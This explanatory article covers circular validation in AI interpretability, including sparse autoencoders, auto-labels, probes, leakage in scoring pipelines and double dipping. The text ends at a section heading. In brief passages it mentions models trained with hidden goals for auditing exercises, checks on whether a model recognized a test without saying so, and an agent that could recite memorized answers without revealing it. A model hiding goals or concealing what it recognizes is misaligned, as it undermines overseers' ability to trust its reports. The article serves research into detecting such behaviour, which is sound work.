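# Circular validation in interpretability: when the tool that names a behavior's cause also confirms it

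## What it means to name the cause of a behavior

Interpretability is the field of AI research that studies what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that the field exists because developers design a network's training procedure but not the network that results. A large language model, the kind of network behind chat assistants, converts text into long lists of numbers, transforms them layer by layer, and computes the next word from the final ones. These numbers are the model's activations, and most interpretability tools read or alter them.

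People often use a tool that names a behavior's cause after a model has done something nobody planned. To check the tool, an evaluator compares its answer with a reference cause, which the evaluator treats as correct. If the reference cause depends on the tool's output, the check is circular validation. The answer and the reference cause can then agree even when the tool is wrong, so their agreement doesn't show that the tool is accurate.

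Put that baldly, the mistake looks hard to make. It becomes easier once several people use the word "cause" for different things.

### Three meanings of "the cause"

In a hypothetical case, a university gives its students a writing assistant that uses a language model to give feedback on essays. Staff notice that it praises weak essays. For example, it calls an essay with no thesis and two factual errors "insightful and well structured". Three people investigate. The first reports that the praise appears when students mention how hard they worked. The second reports that an internal state corresponding to flattery is active while the model composes its reply. The third reports that human raters preferred kind feedback to accurate feedback during training.

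These reports do not conflict, because one concerns the prompt, another the model's internal state and another its training. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in a footnote. It defines an explanation as a claim about behavior that experiments on the prompt can test, as distinct from an account of the model's internal computation or of the training data.

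To test a claim about the prompt, the investigator runs a prompt counterfactual, which means editing the text, sampling many replies to both versions, and comparing how often the behavior occurs. Here, the investigator deletes "I worked on this for three weeks" and counts the compliments with and without it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reports a similar test on feedback about math solutions, arguments and poems. GPT-4 often judged the feedback more positive when the prompt included a line such as "I wrote the poem" or "I really like the poem", and less positive when it included a statement of dislike. Framing can have an even larger effect. In an experiment from *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed sycophantically 93% of the time under a casual framing, 5% under a neutral one and 2% under an expert one.

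The prompt feature that causes a behavior may be one a reader would not suspect. Karvonen and colleagues found that Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, misstated the range of a small function in 26 of 30 replies. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, the model made the error in 1 of 30 replies.

Testing a claim about an internal state calls for a different experiment, in which the investigator keeps the prompt the same and changes the model's activations as it runs. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports such experiments on three models, using separate activation directions for flattering praise and for sycophantic agreement. Pushing the activations along the praise direction changed how much the models flattered, independently of how readily they agreed. The state that produces kind words about an essay can therefore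 differ from the one that produces agreement with a false claim, so "sycophancy" may be too coarse a name for the state behind the essay assistant's compliments.

Training is the hardest of the three to test because a clean experiment requires training a second model without the suspect data and checking whether it still praises weak essays. Researchers seldom do this at realistic scale because of the cost, though Barez and colleagues cite one case in which a team trained three models of 6.9 billion parameters on differently filtered data. Less demanding methods estimate a training example's influence from the model's gradients, the quantities that govern how training adjusts it, but these estimates contain approximation errors. Inspecting the data is easier still but provides weaker evidence. Barez and colleagues place the origin of sycophancy mainly in post-training, the later stage in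 which developers tune a model toward responses that people prefer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of human preference data and found that preferred responses were only somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Raters' preferences may therefore explain flattery on some kinds of prompt but not others.

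All three reports about the essay assistant can be true together because they describe different points in one process. Training on the raters' choices gave the model weights under which a mention of hard work produces an internal state that makes praise more likely. Each experiment intervenes at one point and can also change whatever comes later, so one experiment cannot replace another. If deleting the sentence about three weeks' work stops the praise, the deletion does not show whether the sentence acted through a state that amounts to flattery or through a representation of the writer as a beginner who needs encouragement. If suppressing the flattery state stops the praise, the investigator still does not know which words triggered that state or which training examples produced it. "Flattery caused it" is therefore too vague to check until the person who claims it picks one of the three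 meanings.

### How the tools work

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. To train one, researchers run the model on a large body of text and record its activations at one chosen place. Call one such list of numbers $h$. The SAE first computes a coefficient for every entry in its dictionary, $z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}})$, where $\sigma$ is a function that sets negative values to zero. It then rebuilds the activations as $\hat{h} = W_{\text{out}}z$. Each column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is one direction, or feature, and the matching entry of $z$ is the strength with which that feature is active. Training adjusts the matrices to minimize

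$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used this form. The left term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The right term adds up the sizes of all the coefficients, which penalizes the SAE for using many features at once. $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty.

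Penalizing the number of active features would be more direct, but a count provides no useful gradient for training, so the penalty uses the sum of the coefficients' sizes instead. An SAE could halve this penalty without becoming any sparser by halving every coefficient and doubling the length of every direction, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing each direction's length at one. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest coefficients.

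The dictionary is much larger than the list of activations, commonly four to eight times as large in a model's middle layers. An SAE trained on a layer with 4,096 activations might have 32,768 features, of which a few dozen are active on any given word.

The formula doesn't refer to flattery, essays or any other behavior. The SAE learns whatever directions rebuild the activations using few active features at a time, and it does not rebuild them fully. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports that when researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of a 16-million-feature SAE, its text prediction fell to the level of a model with a tenth of its pretraining compute. The features an SAE learns also depend on its training text. SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained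 on chat transcripts had them. The SAE may therefore have no feature for the state that drives the essay assistant's praise, and some other feature will still be the most active.

A feature starts as a direction with no name. To produce an auto-label, a pipeline collects the texts on which the feature is most active and has a language model write a short description of what they share. If the texts are thank-you notes, glowing reviews and teachers' comments on children's drawings, the label might be "warm praise for someone's work". In the classic version of the pipeline, another language model then predicts from the label alone how active the feature will be on new texts. A high correlation between predicted and real activity is evidence that the label describes when the feature is active. Neither this check nor a description drawn from the feature's most active texts shows whether the feature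 makes the model write praise. Such descriptions can also depend on the choice of texts. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study in which human annotators gave the same directions in a language model very different meanings when their examples came from different datasets.

To train a probe, someone must first choose a property to look for, whereas an SAE finds its directions without human labels. For the essay assistant, the investigator might gather a thousand replies, have teachers mark each one as deserved or undeserved praise, record the activations $h$ at the end of each reply, and fit a simple classifier to them. A linear probe has a list of weights $w$ and an offset $b$, and it predicts "undeserved" when $w \cdot h + b$ is above zero. The investigator then measures its accuracy on replies not used in the fitting.

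A flexible enough classifier can find patterns in almost anything. A common safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from the real probe's. If the real probe scores 90% and the random-label probe 85%, the 90% is weak evidence that the model represents the property. Even a probe that passes this test shows only that the information is present in the activations. The model might represent "this writer is a student" at every layer without that affecting its feedback. Barez and colleagues therefore consider it inappropriate to use probing to claim that a model uses a property.

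Unlike these reading tools, steering and ablation change the model's computation. To steer a model, the investigator picks a direction $v$ and replaces the activations $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ as the model runs, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The direction can be an SAE feature or a probe's weights, but it is often a difference of averages, such as the mean activations over flattering replies minus the mean over frank ones. The model then computes its remaining layers from the altered activations, and the investigator looks for a change in the output.

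Ablation removes something. To ablate a direction $w$, the investigator subtracts the part of the activations that lies along it:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

The resulting $\tilde{h}$ has no component along $w$ and is otherwise unchanged. To ablate a single SAE feature, the investigator can instead subtract that feature's direction multiplied by its coefficient. Researchers also ablate whole components of a network by setting their output to zero.

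### Planted and natural behaviors

Researchers know the cause of some behaviors in advance because they planted them, meaning they trained them into the model on purpose. For example, they could take a copy of the essay assistant and train it further on thousands of transcripts in which the reply praises any essay whose author mentions being in their first year. Barez and colleagues describe an exercise of this kind in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and then asked teams who did not know the goal to find it. The reference cause came from the researchers' own records, which existed before anyone used a tool on the model.

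Even so, the records contain the training data and the intended trigger in the prompt, but not the internal state that connects the two, because no one chooses that state in ordinary training. Researchers who want to know the internal cause in advance have to set it themselves. Sharkey and colleagues describe doing this by writing the weights of a toy network by hand, compiling a simple program into weights, or training a conventional model with interchange intervention training, which enforces an explanation chosen beforehand.

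The university's assistant displays a natural behavior, one that nobody deliberately trained into it. No record lists its cause. The developer may hold millions of preference comparisons with nothing to mark the ones that mattered. Karvonen and colleagues note that the true causes of a model's behavior are usually unknown, so nobody can check an explanation against them directly. Their pipeline writes explanations of natural behaviors, but they do not treat these as ground truth because many are probably partly wrong or miss an important driver. Instead, they score explanations against the measured outcomes of prompt edits. This requires experiments and yields a reference cause only in the prompt sense.

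An investigator who evaluates an SAE without a reference cause is tempted to treat the label produced by the SAE and its labeling pipeline as the correct answer. The label is short and readable, it fits what the investigator already suspected, and no other candidate is available. The temptation is strongest in the cases where investigators most want the tools. Karvonen and colleagues point to Anthropic's safety reports on two Claude models, in which staff used interpretability tools to ask, for instance, whether a model had recognized a test without writing that it had. Staff had no other way to check the answer, and Anthropic mostly hedged its conclusions. Others have been less careful, according to Sharkey and colleagues, whose review treats every description of a network's parts as a hypothesis until someone validates it. They write that mistaking hypotheses for conclusions has been "commonplace"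 in the field.

In the case of the essay assistant, the investigator runs an SAE on the replies to weak essays, finds that a feature auto-labeled "flattering the author" is active in most of them, and records flattery as the cause of the praise. She then evaluates the SAE by testing whether it finds the cause, with flattery as the correct answer. The SAE gets a perfect score, but it would have gotten one even if the assistant had been responding to the word "first-year" and flattery had played no part, because the correct answer came from the SAE's own output.

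## Checking whether the tool supplied the answer it is scored against

The mistake with the essay assistant is easy to spot because one person took every step. In a larger investigation, the reference cause may come from a spreadsheet that a colleague filled in months earlier, and nobody remembers what the colleague was looking at. The evaluator therefore starts by writing down every step that led to the reference cause, from choosing the transcripts to recording the answer. She then marks each step whose result would have changed if the tool's output had been different.

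The record for the essay assistant now includes one more step, in which a colleague read some of the replies and agreed with the investigator's conclusion.

| Step | What decided the result | Depends on the SAE? |
|---|---|---|
| Collect replies to weak essays | Teachers' grades | No |
| Pick the feature active in most of them | The SAE's activity readings | Yes |
| Read its auto-label, "flattering the author" | A language model, shown texts on which the feature is most active | Yes |
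| Record flattery as the cause | The auto-label | Yes |
| Colleague reads twenty replies and agrees | Her own reading, after hearing the label | Yes |

The last row is easy to miss because the colleague never opened the SAE and formed her own opinion of the replies. But she already knew the proposed answer, and kind replies to weak essays fit more than one description. If the label had been "encouraging a beginner", she might have agreed with that too. The evaluator should also mark any step that nobody can reconstruct, because an undocumented step can't support a claim of independence.

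A mark alone doesn't show that the validation was circular. Interpretability tools are good at suggesting causes that nobody had thought of, and it's fine to use them that way. If the SAE had only made the investigator suspect flattery, and a separate experiment had then established the cause, the reference cause would come from the experiment. The marks show the evaluator where to check whether the investigator accepted the tool's answer without testing it.

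### Where the tool's output gets in

Sometimes the tool's output is part of the definition of the cause. An investigator might write that the assistant praises weak essays "because feature 4123 is active", where 4123 is an entry in the SAE's dictionary. Nobody can check whether feature 4123 was active without running the SAE, so the SAE can't be wrong about it. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, a web page that assesses SAE features against standards from several sciences, gives the example of a feature labeled "deception". The claim is circular if the only result that would count against the label is the feature staying inactive on deceptive text, because the label was based on the feature's activity. The page adds that an SAE constructs the features it measures, and that separate training runs produce different dictionaries. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) describes an experiment in which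 about a third of the features in a larger SAE were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data. Feature 4123 may therefore have no counterpart in another SAE of the same model. The investigator can avoid the problem by stating the cause in terms that something else can measure, such as "the assistant praises more when the student mentions effort".

An auto-label can also be tested on the texts it was written from. Finding warm praise in those texts does not validate the label "warm praise for someone's work", because the label is a summary of them. Most scoring pipelines set aside other texts for the test, but the separation can break by accident. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined delphi, a public pipeline that writes and scores auto-labels. Delphi's code reset the random number generator to the same starting value before drawing the labeling examples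 and again before drawing the test examples. As a result, 10 of the 50 test examples for every feature had already gone to the model that wrote the label. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this by drawing the two sets from separate articles, with about 500,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in each.

Keeping the texts apart doesn't remove every leak. Chen also studied stored tests on Neuronpedia, a public site that hosts SAE features. In each test, a language model reads the auto-label and a short passage with some tokens marked, then judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. When the feature is active in a passage, the pipeline usually centers the passage on the most active token and marks that token. In passages where the feature is inactive, the marks nearly always fall elsewhere. A rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the center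 token is marked scored 0.979 on 500 features, where 0.5 is guessing. The language models that read the label scored 0.838. Because the pipeline used the SAE's activations to cut and mark the passages, the position of the marks usually revealed the answer.

There are reasons not to read too much into the gap. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code. When the marks in inactive passages were placed at random instead, the rule scored 0.880 and its lead was no longer statistically clear. A different rule that only counts the marks, and so doesn't depend on their placement, scored 0.969. Chen found little sign that the language models were using the center mark, though only 16 test items per model could have shown it. A preregistered test on 49 features did not show that the cue changed which features scored best. So a label that scores higher than another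 may well be the better label, but a score of 0.84 alone is weak evidence that a label is right. Chen recommends reporting the best rule that ignores the label beside every score, and counting a score as evidence only if shuffling the labels among features destroys it. On passages cut at random points, one scoring model's predictions correlated with the feature's real activity at 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones.

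The same transcripts can be used both to choose a feature and to test it. The investigator searches 32,768 features for one that is active in flattering replies and inactive in frank ones, then reports how well it separates those same replies. With so many candidates, some will separate them by luck. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) notes that discovery methods often scan many candidates and adjust their hypotheses along the way, and that an estimate from one fixed sample can mislead in such cases.

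The tool can also supply the answer when it is used to measure the outcome. Suppose the investigator suppresses the flattery feature and wants to know whether praise has become rarer. Having teachers read the new replies would take a week, so she checks the feature's activity instead. It has fallen because she suppressed it, which doesn't show that praise is rarer. A less obvious version uses a probe trained on replies that the SAE sorted into flattering and frank. This probe isn't independent of the SAE, because it learned from the SAE's mistakes as well as its correct labels. An internal measurement can also change while the behavior stays the same. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a related case, in which a probe predicts a property accurately but steering along its direction fails to change behavior reliably. To find out whether praise has become rarer, the investigator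 needs a count of the compliments in the replies.

Finally, the same person or language model may both propose the cause and judge it. Suppose a model writes the label "flattering the author" and later decides whether flattery explains a new batch of replies. If it counts any warm sentence as flattery, it will make the same mistake both times, and its verdict will agree with its label. Auto-label scoring commonly uses one model in both roles. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), Gemini Flash both wrote and scored explanations, with GPT-4o-mini as an alternative writer. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the same arrangement in SAEBench, a benchmark for SAEs, where one model writes a feature's description and then predicts which held-out texts activate the feature.

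The circularity in SAEBench is limited because the feature's measured activity decides whether each prediction is correct, so a bad description can still score poorly. But the test can fail to catch a description that works only for the model that wrote it, because that model understands the words in a way other readers don't. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, two models from different companies each write descriptions and test the other's. An investigator working with people can do something similar by giving the replies to a judge who hasn't seen the label.

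### How much copying inflates agreement

A short calculation shows how much these leaks can raise a tool's score. Suppose each of many behaviors has $k$ candidate causes, one of them correct. The tool names the correct cause with probability $t$. An independent reference, whose errors are unrelated to the tool's, names it with probability $r$. When either is wrong, it is equally likely to pick any of the $k-1$ wrong causes.

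The tool and the reference can agree in two ways. Both are right with probability $tr$. Both are wrong with probability $(1-t)(1-r)$, and in that case they land on the same wrong cause one time in $k-1$. If only one of them is right, they disagree. The expected agreement is

$$A = tr + \frac{(1-t)(1-r)}{k-1}$$

Now let a share $c$ of the reference causes be copies of the tool's answer. Those cases always agree, and the rest agree at the rate $A$. The evaluator observes

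$$A_{\text{obs}} = c + (1-c)A$$

If a tool is right half the time, a reference is right 90% of the time, and there are five candidate causes, then $A = 0.45 + 0.0125$, or about 46%. If 60% of the references are copied from the tool's answers, observed agreement is $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4625$, or about 79%. The tool hasn't improved, but a reader who saw only the 79% would think it fairly good. If every reference is a copy, agreement is 100% whatever the tool's accuracy $t$ is.

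The table gives observed agreement for tools of different quality, with the same reference and the same five candidates. A tool that picks at random is right 20% of the time.

| Tool's true accuracy | No copies | 30% copies | 60% copies | All copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 44% | 68% | 100% |
| 50% | 46% | 62% | 79% | 100% |
| 80% | 73% | 81% | 89% | 100% |
| 100% | 90% | 93% | 96% | 100% |

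With no copies, the perfect tool scores 70 percentage points higher than the random one. With 60% copies, the gap is 28 points, and the random tool scores 68%. Copying raises every tool's score and raises the worst tools' scores most, which makes good and bad tools harder to tell apart.

Even a perfect tool can't be expected to agree with an independent reference more often than the reference is right, which is 90% of the time in the table. Higher agreement is a warning sign. If the evaluator has grounds to think her reference is right about 90% of the time, and the tool agrees with it in 97% of a large sample, some of the references probably depend on the tool, or the two share an error.

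The formula assumes that wrong answers spread evenly, but in practice some explanations are more popular than others. If every wrong answer fell on the same popular cause, the second term would lose its divisor, and independent agreement in the example would rise from 46% to 50%. The increase is small because the reference is usually right. With a reference that is right only half the time, agreement would rise from 31% to 50%.

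The formula also treats each reference as either a copy or fully independent, but the tool's answer usually influences people only partly. A reviewer who sees the tool's answer first and accepts it unless something looks badly wrong produces a large $c$ without meaning to copy. An evaluator can estimate this effect by having reviewers judge some cases with the tool's answer visible and others without it.

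If the record shows which reference answers were copied from the tool, the evaluator should drop those cases and score the tool on the rest. In a set of 100 cases with 60 copies, only the other 40 provide information about the tool's accuracy.

### What result could have counted against the tool?

When nobody can estimate $c$ and the record of steps is incomplete, the evaluator can still ask what result could have been evidence against the tool. When the investigator scored her SAE against its own label, no result could have been. When the colleague read twenty replies, unkind ones might have been, but the investigator had picked the replies because they were kind. If the teachers had counted compliments with the flattery feature suppressed, an unchanged count would have been evidence against the SAE.

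Lin and Liu want authors to answer this question in their papers. For each core assumption behind a causal claim, they ask for a direct test, an analysis of how the conclusion would change if the assumption were false, or a statement of what finding would count against it. Mechanistic Validity suggests two such findings for the "deception" feature. Steering along it might fail to increase deceptive output, or an SAE trained from a different random initialization might contain no similar feature. Either could happen, so passing both tests would be informative.

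The question also exposes failures unrelated to copying. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested whether the internal direction for refusing a request lies among the directions that carry moral content. The method measures how much of one direction falls inside the space spanned by a set of others. As a positive control, a case where the right answer is already known, Reblitz-Richardson applied the method to directions that did carry moral content. At the point where OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, settles whether to refuse, those directions scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the threshold of 0.557 set by random directions. A low score for refusal at that point would have seemed to show that refusal has little to do with morality, but known moral directions also score low there. The model's activity at that point varies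 along only about 15 effective dimensions, too few for the method to tell the directions apart.

The calculation above shows how circular evidence differs from weak evidence. Suppose the tool and an independent reference agree on one case. The probability of agreement is $r$, or 0.9, if the tool is right and $(1-r)/(k-1)$, or 0.025, if it is wrong. Agreement is therefore 36 times as likely when the tool is right, which makes it strong evidence. For a poor reference that is right only 30% of the time, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.175, a ratio of about 1.7. Agreement with it is weak evidence that the tool is right, but agreement with further independent references of the same quality would add to that evidence. A reference copied from the tool always agrees with it, whether the tool is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1 and stays at 1 however many copies are collected.

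Much of the evidence in interpretability is weak in this sense but not circular, and it is still worth keeping. If steering along the flattery direction produces more compliments, that is a real result because it might not have happened, but it leaves open whether the model uses that direction when nobody is steering it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) also points out that several distinct features can appear to influence the same behavior, with no principled way to tell which of them is the real mechanism. An auto-label's correct predictions of a feature's activity on new texts are also weak evidence about the cause of the praise, but they aren't circular, because they could have been wrong.

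Some tests that could fail in principle almost never do. Joshi and colleagues cite work showing that auto-label scores can be high even on random structure, where there is nothing for a label to describe. An evaluator who gets a high score should run the same pipeline on something meaningless, such as a model with random weights, and see whether the score drops.

### How common the problem is

Two papers from 2026 tried to measure how often interpretability research claims more than its tests support. Neither counted circular validation specifically, so they are only indirect evidence of how often a tool is scored against its own answer.

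Lin and Liu argue that validation is not identification. They use "validation" for a measured result, such as how much the output changes when researchers remove a component, and "identification" for the reasoning that ties the result to one particular cause. That reasoning depends on assumptions, for example that removing the component didn't also disturb something else. They chose ten well-known papers from four branches of the field, and one coder checked whether each stated such assumptions. None had a section devoted to them, though six discussed them in part. Five papers treated a validation result as support for a causal claim without separating the two, three did so with caveats, and two, written mainly to criticize existing methods, clearly separated them. None of the ten contained a test designed to falsify its own causal claim, although three examined how sensitive their conclusions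 were.

In the larger audit, two human coders read 30 papers, and neither found a section on assumptions in any of them. Between 19 and 26 of the papers used a validation result in place of an argument about the cause, depending on how the coders' disagreements were resolved. The problem was most consistent in work on SAEs, where all six papers did this even under the stricter count. Two of the seven papers that swap activations between two runs of a model did so. Lin and Liu attribute the difference to earlier work on how such swaps can mislead.

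The coders worked from titles, abstracts and basic publication details, and an abstract rarely shows whether a paper has a section on its assumptions. The result of zero out of 30 was therefore almost certain, and most of the support for that finding comes from the ten papers whose main text the coder searched. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between the coders was moderate, at 0.43, on whether a paper substituted validation for identification, and only 0.26 on whether it disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu describe the counts as a pattern, not an estimate for the whole field, which seems right.

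Joshi and colleagues compare the strength of claims with the strength of the methods behind them, using three levels. Methods at the lowest level, such as probing, show that two things go together. Methods at the middle level, such as steering, show that changing one thing changes another. Methods at the top level support claims about what would have happened in a particular case, or claims that only one mechanism is responsible. A claim has a gap when its wording belongs to a higher level than its method. For example, "the model encodes flattery" has a gap of two levels if it rests on a probe alone.

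Of 185 scored claims in 50 papers, 53.5% had a gap, usually of one level, and 12.4% had a gap of two levels. In a typical one-level gap, researchers swapped activations between two runs of a model and described the parts they found as "the" circuit, as if no others could produce the behavior. When Joshi and colleagues excused cases that rested only on conventional phrasing, such as the word "the", the share with a gap fell to 47.0%.

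Claude Opus 4.5 found the claims and rated them, with some human oversight. Seven models, including Opus 4.5, then rated the same claims under fixed instructions. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4% for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% for Mistral Large. Opus 4.5 gave 41.9% in this second round, more than eleven points below its first figure. These ratings don't give a stable estimate of how often the field overstates its results, though every rater put the share at a third or more. Agreement among the models wouldn't settle the question either because, as Joshi and colleagues point out, all of them learned from text that includes interpretability papers. People checked 43 of the claims against the original papers and found that 84% of those needed no correction.

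Joshi and colleagues also warn against citing their rate as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. They measured wording, and they counted hedged and unhedged claims the same way. The strength of a claim's wording in an abstract is a poor guide to the strength of the test behind it, so anyone judging whether a cause has been established has to read the method.

### Published explanations as a reference

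Scoring a tool against explanations that human experts published before anyone ran it can go wrong in several ways, as Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found when they tried it in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. These explanations look independent of the tool because the experts can't have copied its answers.

The tool was a research agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. It received a task that a small language model can do and a list of the model's components known to take part in it. Most of these were attention heads, the parts of a model that select which earlier words to draw information from. The agent ran experiments on each component, formed and tested hypotheses, and described what the component does. A second model, GPT-5, then matched each description to one of the explanations in the original research. Across six tasks the agent did fairly well, though it seldom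 matched the experts completely. A simpler system that received a fixed batch of experimental results and wrote its description in one pass also did fairly well.

Some of the disagreements came from the experts' mistakes. One paper had described a head as attending to the previous word. When Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent careful enough not to call it a "previous-token" head would lose a point. In the formula, $r$ is below 1 even for published work, and nobody knows by how much.

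The more serious problem was that the reference and the tool weren't independent. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude to say, without running any experiments, what it knew about the components behind one of the tasks, in which a model must complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. Claude listed the individual heads and their published roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the paper. Here the tool may be repeating the reference, the reverse of the essay assistant's case, but the effect on agreement is the same. A share $c$ of the matches is no evidence of the agent's ability to investigate. This form of copying is harder to notice because the copied answers may even be correct. But they won't help explain the essay assistant's praise, because nobody has published an explanation of it.

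Claude could recite the published answers, but nothing in its work as the agent revealed this. It did not mention recognizing the task, most of its descriptions avoided the original paper's vocabulary, and its answers were imperfect. On other tasks it showed no direct recall but could guess a plausible mechanism close to the published one. Only a few such tasks exist in the literature, and the range of reasonable guesses is small. A fair evaluation should therefore compare the agent's score with the score of the same model answering without experimental results.

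Haklay and colleagues ran a related check on the task that Claude had memorized, mixing the experimental results with increasing proportions of randomly shuffled ones. If the agent were only reciting the memorized answer, its score should barely change. For both the agent and the simpler system, the score held up until the shuffled share passed 70%, then fell sharply, so memory can't explain the whole performance. Up to that point, the agent may have relied on memory or may have recovered the pattern despite the noise.

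Haklay and colleagues also proposed a score that needs no published explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's output nearly unchanged. They exchanged the weights of pairs of heads, measured how much the output changed, and used these measurements to check whether the heads that the agent had grouped together were closer to one another than to the rest. The score runs from −1 to 1. On the five tasks they tested, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, and the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, better than chance but usually below the experts'. The measurements come from the model's behavior, so neither the agent's memory nor the judge's can inflate them directly. But they test only the grouping, so an agent could sort the heads correctly, describe every group wrongly,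 and still get the same score.

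## Separating the data that suggest a cause from the data that test it

An investigator who chooses a feature and tests it on the same transcripts can mislead herself even if no one is careless with the data. Neuroscientists had the same problem with brain scans and called it "double dipping".

### Double dipping in brain scans

Functional MRI measures activity in roughly 100,000 small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. Researchers often select the voxels that respond to something and analyze only those. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), demonstrated the effect of using the same data for both steps. Volunteers looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers kept the voxels in one brain region whose activity differed between any two conditions. They then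 trained a simple classifier on the odd-numbered scanning runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It identified both the kind of object and the judgment the volunteer was making more than 90% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

The researchers then ran the same analysis on random numbers and got equivalent results. The classifier had never seen the even-numbered runs, but the researchers had used all the runs to choose the voxels, which favored voxels whose noise happened to look alike in both halves. When they chose the voxels from separate data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the judgment also fell to chance, so double dipping had created that finding out of noise. It had also exaggerated the accuracy for the kind of object, which fell to about 75% but remained statistically significant.

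Careful statistics at the selection step don't prevent the exaggeration. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. They located the region by comparing A with D, corrected for the number of voxels searched, and then compared A with B inside it. This second comparison was falsely significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations, because the search had favored voxels whose noise raised their response to A.

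Of 134 functional MRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 57 contained at least one analysis of this kind, and another 20 gave too little detail to tell. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that the 57 papers' main claims were wrong, since some distortions may be small and some claims may rest on other results.

Reusing data is harmless when the selection method can't favor the result if there is no real effect. Choosing voxels by anatomy meets this condition. So does keeping the 500 SAE features that are most active across all the transcripts, regardless of which ones contain the behavior. Small changes can break the condition. Suppose the investigator has 80 flattering replies and 20 frank ones, adds each feature's mean activity in the two groups, and keeps the features with the highest sums. The mean of the 20 frank replies is noisier, so this method favors features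 that were unusually active in them by chance. Those features will look less connected with flattery than they are.

### Searching features that carry no signal

Suppose the investigator has 50 transcripts with undeserved praise, 50 without, and an SAE with 24,576 features, none of which has anything to do with praise. For each feature she computes the standardized difference, which is the mean activity in the first group minus the mean in the second, divided by the feature's standard deviation. For a useless feature the true value is zero, but the measured value varies by luck with a standard error of

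$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{50} + \tfrac{1}{50}} = 0.2$$

A single useless feature will seldom show a difference above 0.4. But the investigator keeps the best of 24,576 features, and the largest of that many independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 4.1. Her best feature will therefore show a difference of about $4.1 \times 0.2$, or 0.8, which statisticians conventionally call a large effect. On 100 new transcripts, the same feature's expected difference is zero, and its chance of reaching 0.8 again is about 1 in 30,000.

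This calculation assumes that the scores are normally distributed and independent. Features that tend to be active together act like fewer independent draws, which lowers the expected maximum. Normality is also doubtful because most SAE features are silent on most text, so a group's mean may depend on a handful of transcripts. If a feature is active in only 5 of the 100 transcripts, all five will fall in the praise group by chance about 2.8% of the time. About 28 of every 1,000 such features would therefore be active only where the assistant flatters, and would look like perfect detectors of flattery.

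The investigator can guard against chance findings by using a stricter significance threshold. If she divides the usual 5% error rate by the number of features, the best feature needs a difference of about 0.92 to count as significant. A single feature chosen in advance and tested on 100 new transcripts needs a difference of only 0.33, so splitting the data makes real effects much easier to detect.

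However, a split doesn't help the investigator find that feature. If one feature had a true difference of 0.5, about 150 useless features would show a larger difference by chance in the first 100 transcripts. She would probably choose one of them, and it would fail on the new data. The split would keep her from making a false claim, but she still wouldn't know the cause. With 400 transcripts in each group, the largest chance difference among the useless features would be only about 0.3, and the real feature would stand out.

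Some methods correct for the search without splitting the data. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, looked for features related to the sentiment of movie reviews in Pythia-70M, a small open model. The method generates an imitation of each feature without using the sentiment labels. Each imitation has the same correlations with the other features as the original. A classifier then assigns weights to the features and imitations together. A useless feature is equally likely to get more or less weight than its imitation, so the number of features that get less weight by a given margin estimates the number of useless features that get more weight by that margin. Enkhbayar kept 129 of 512 features, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries on average.

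The 512 were the most active of 32,768 features. Choosing them this way was harmless because it ignored the sentiment labels. The guarantee is less secure because it relies on normally distributed imitations of features that are often inactive. Enkhbayar also reuses data to argue that the method worked. The selected features scored 5.4 times as high as the rejected ones, but they were selected by that score, so a gap was certain. The classifier's 77.4% accuracy was also measured on the sentences used to fit it.

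### Making the split

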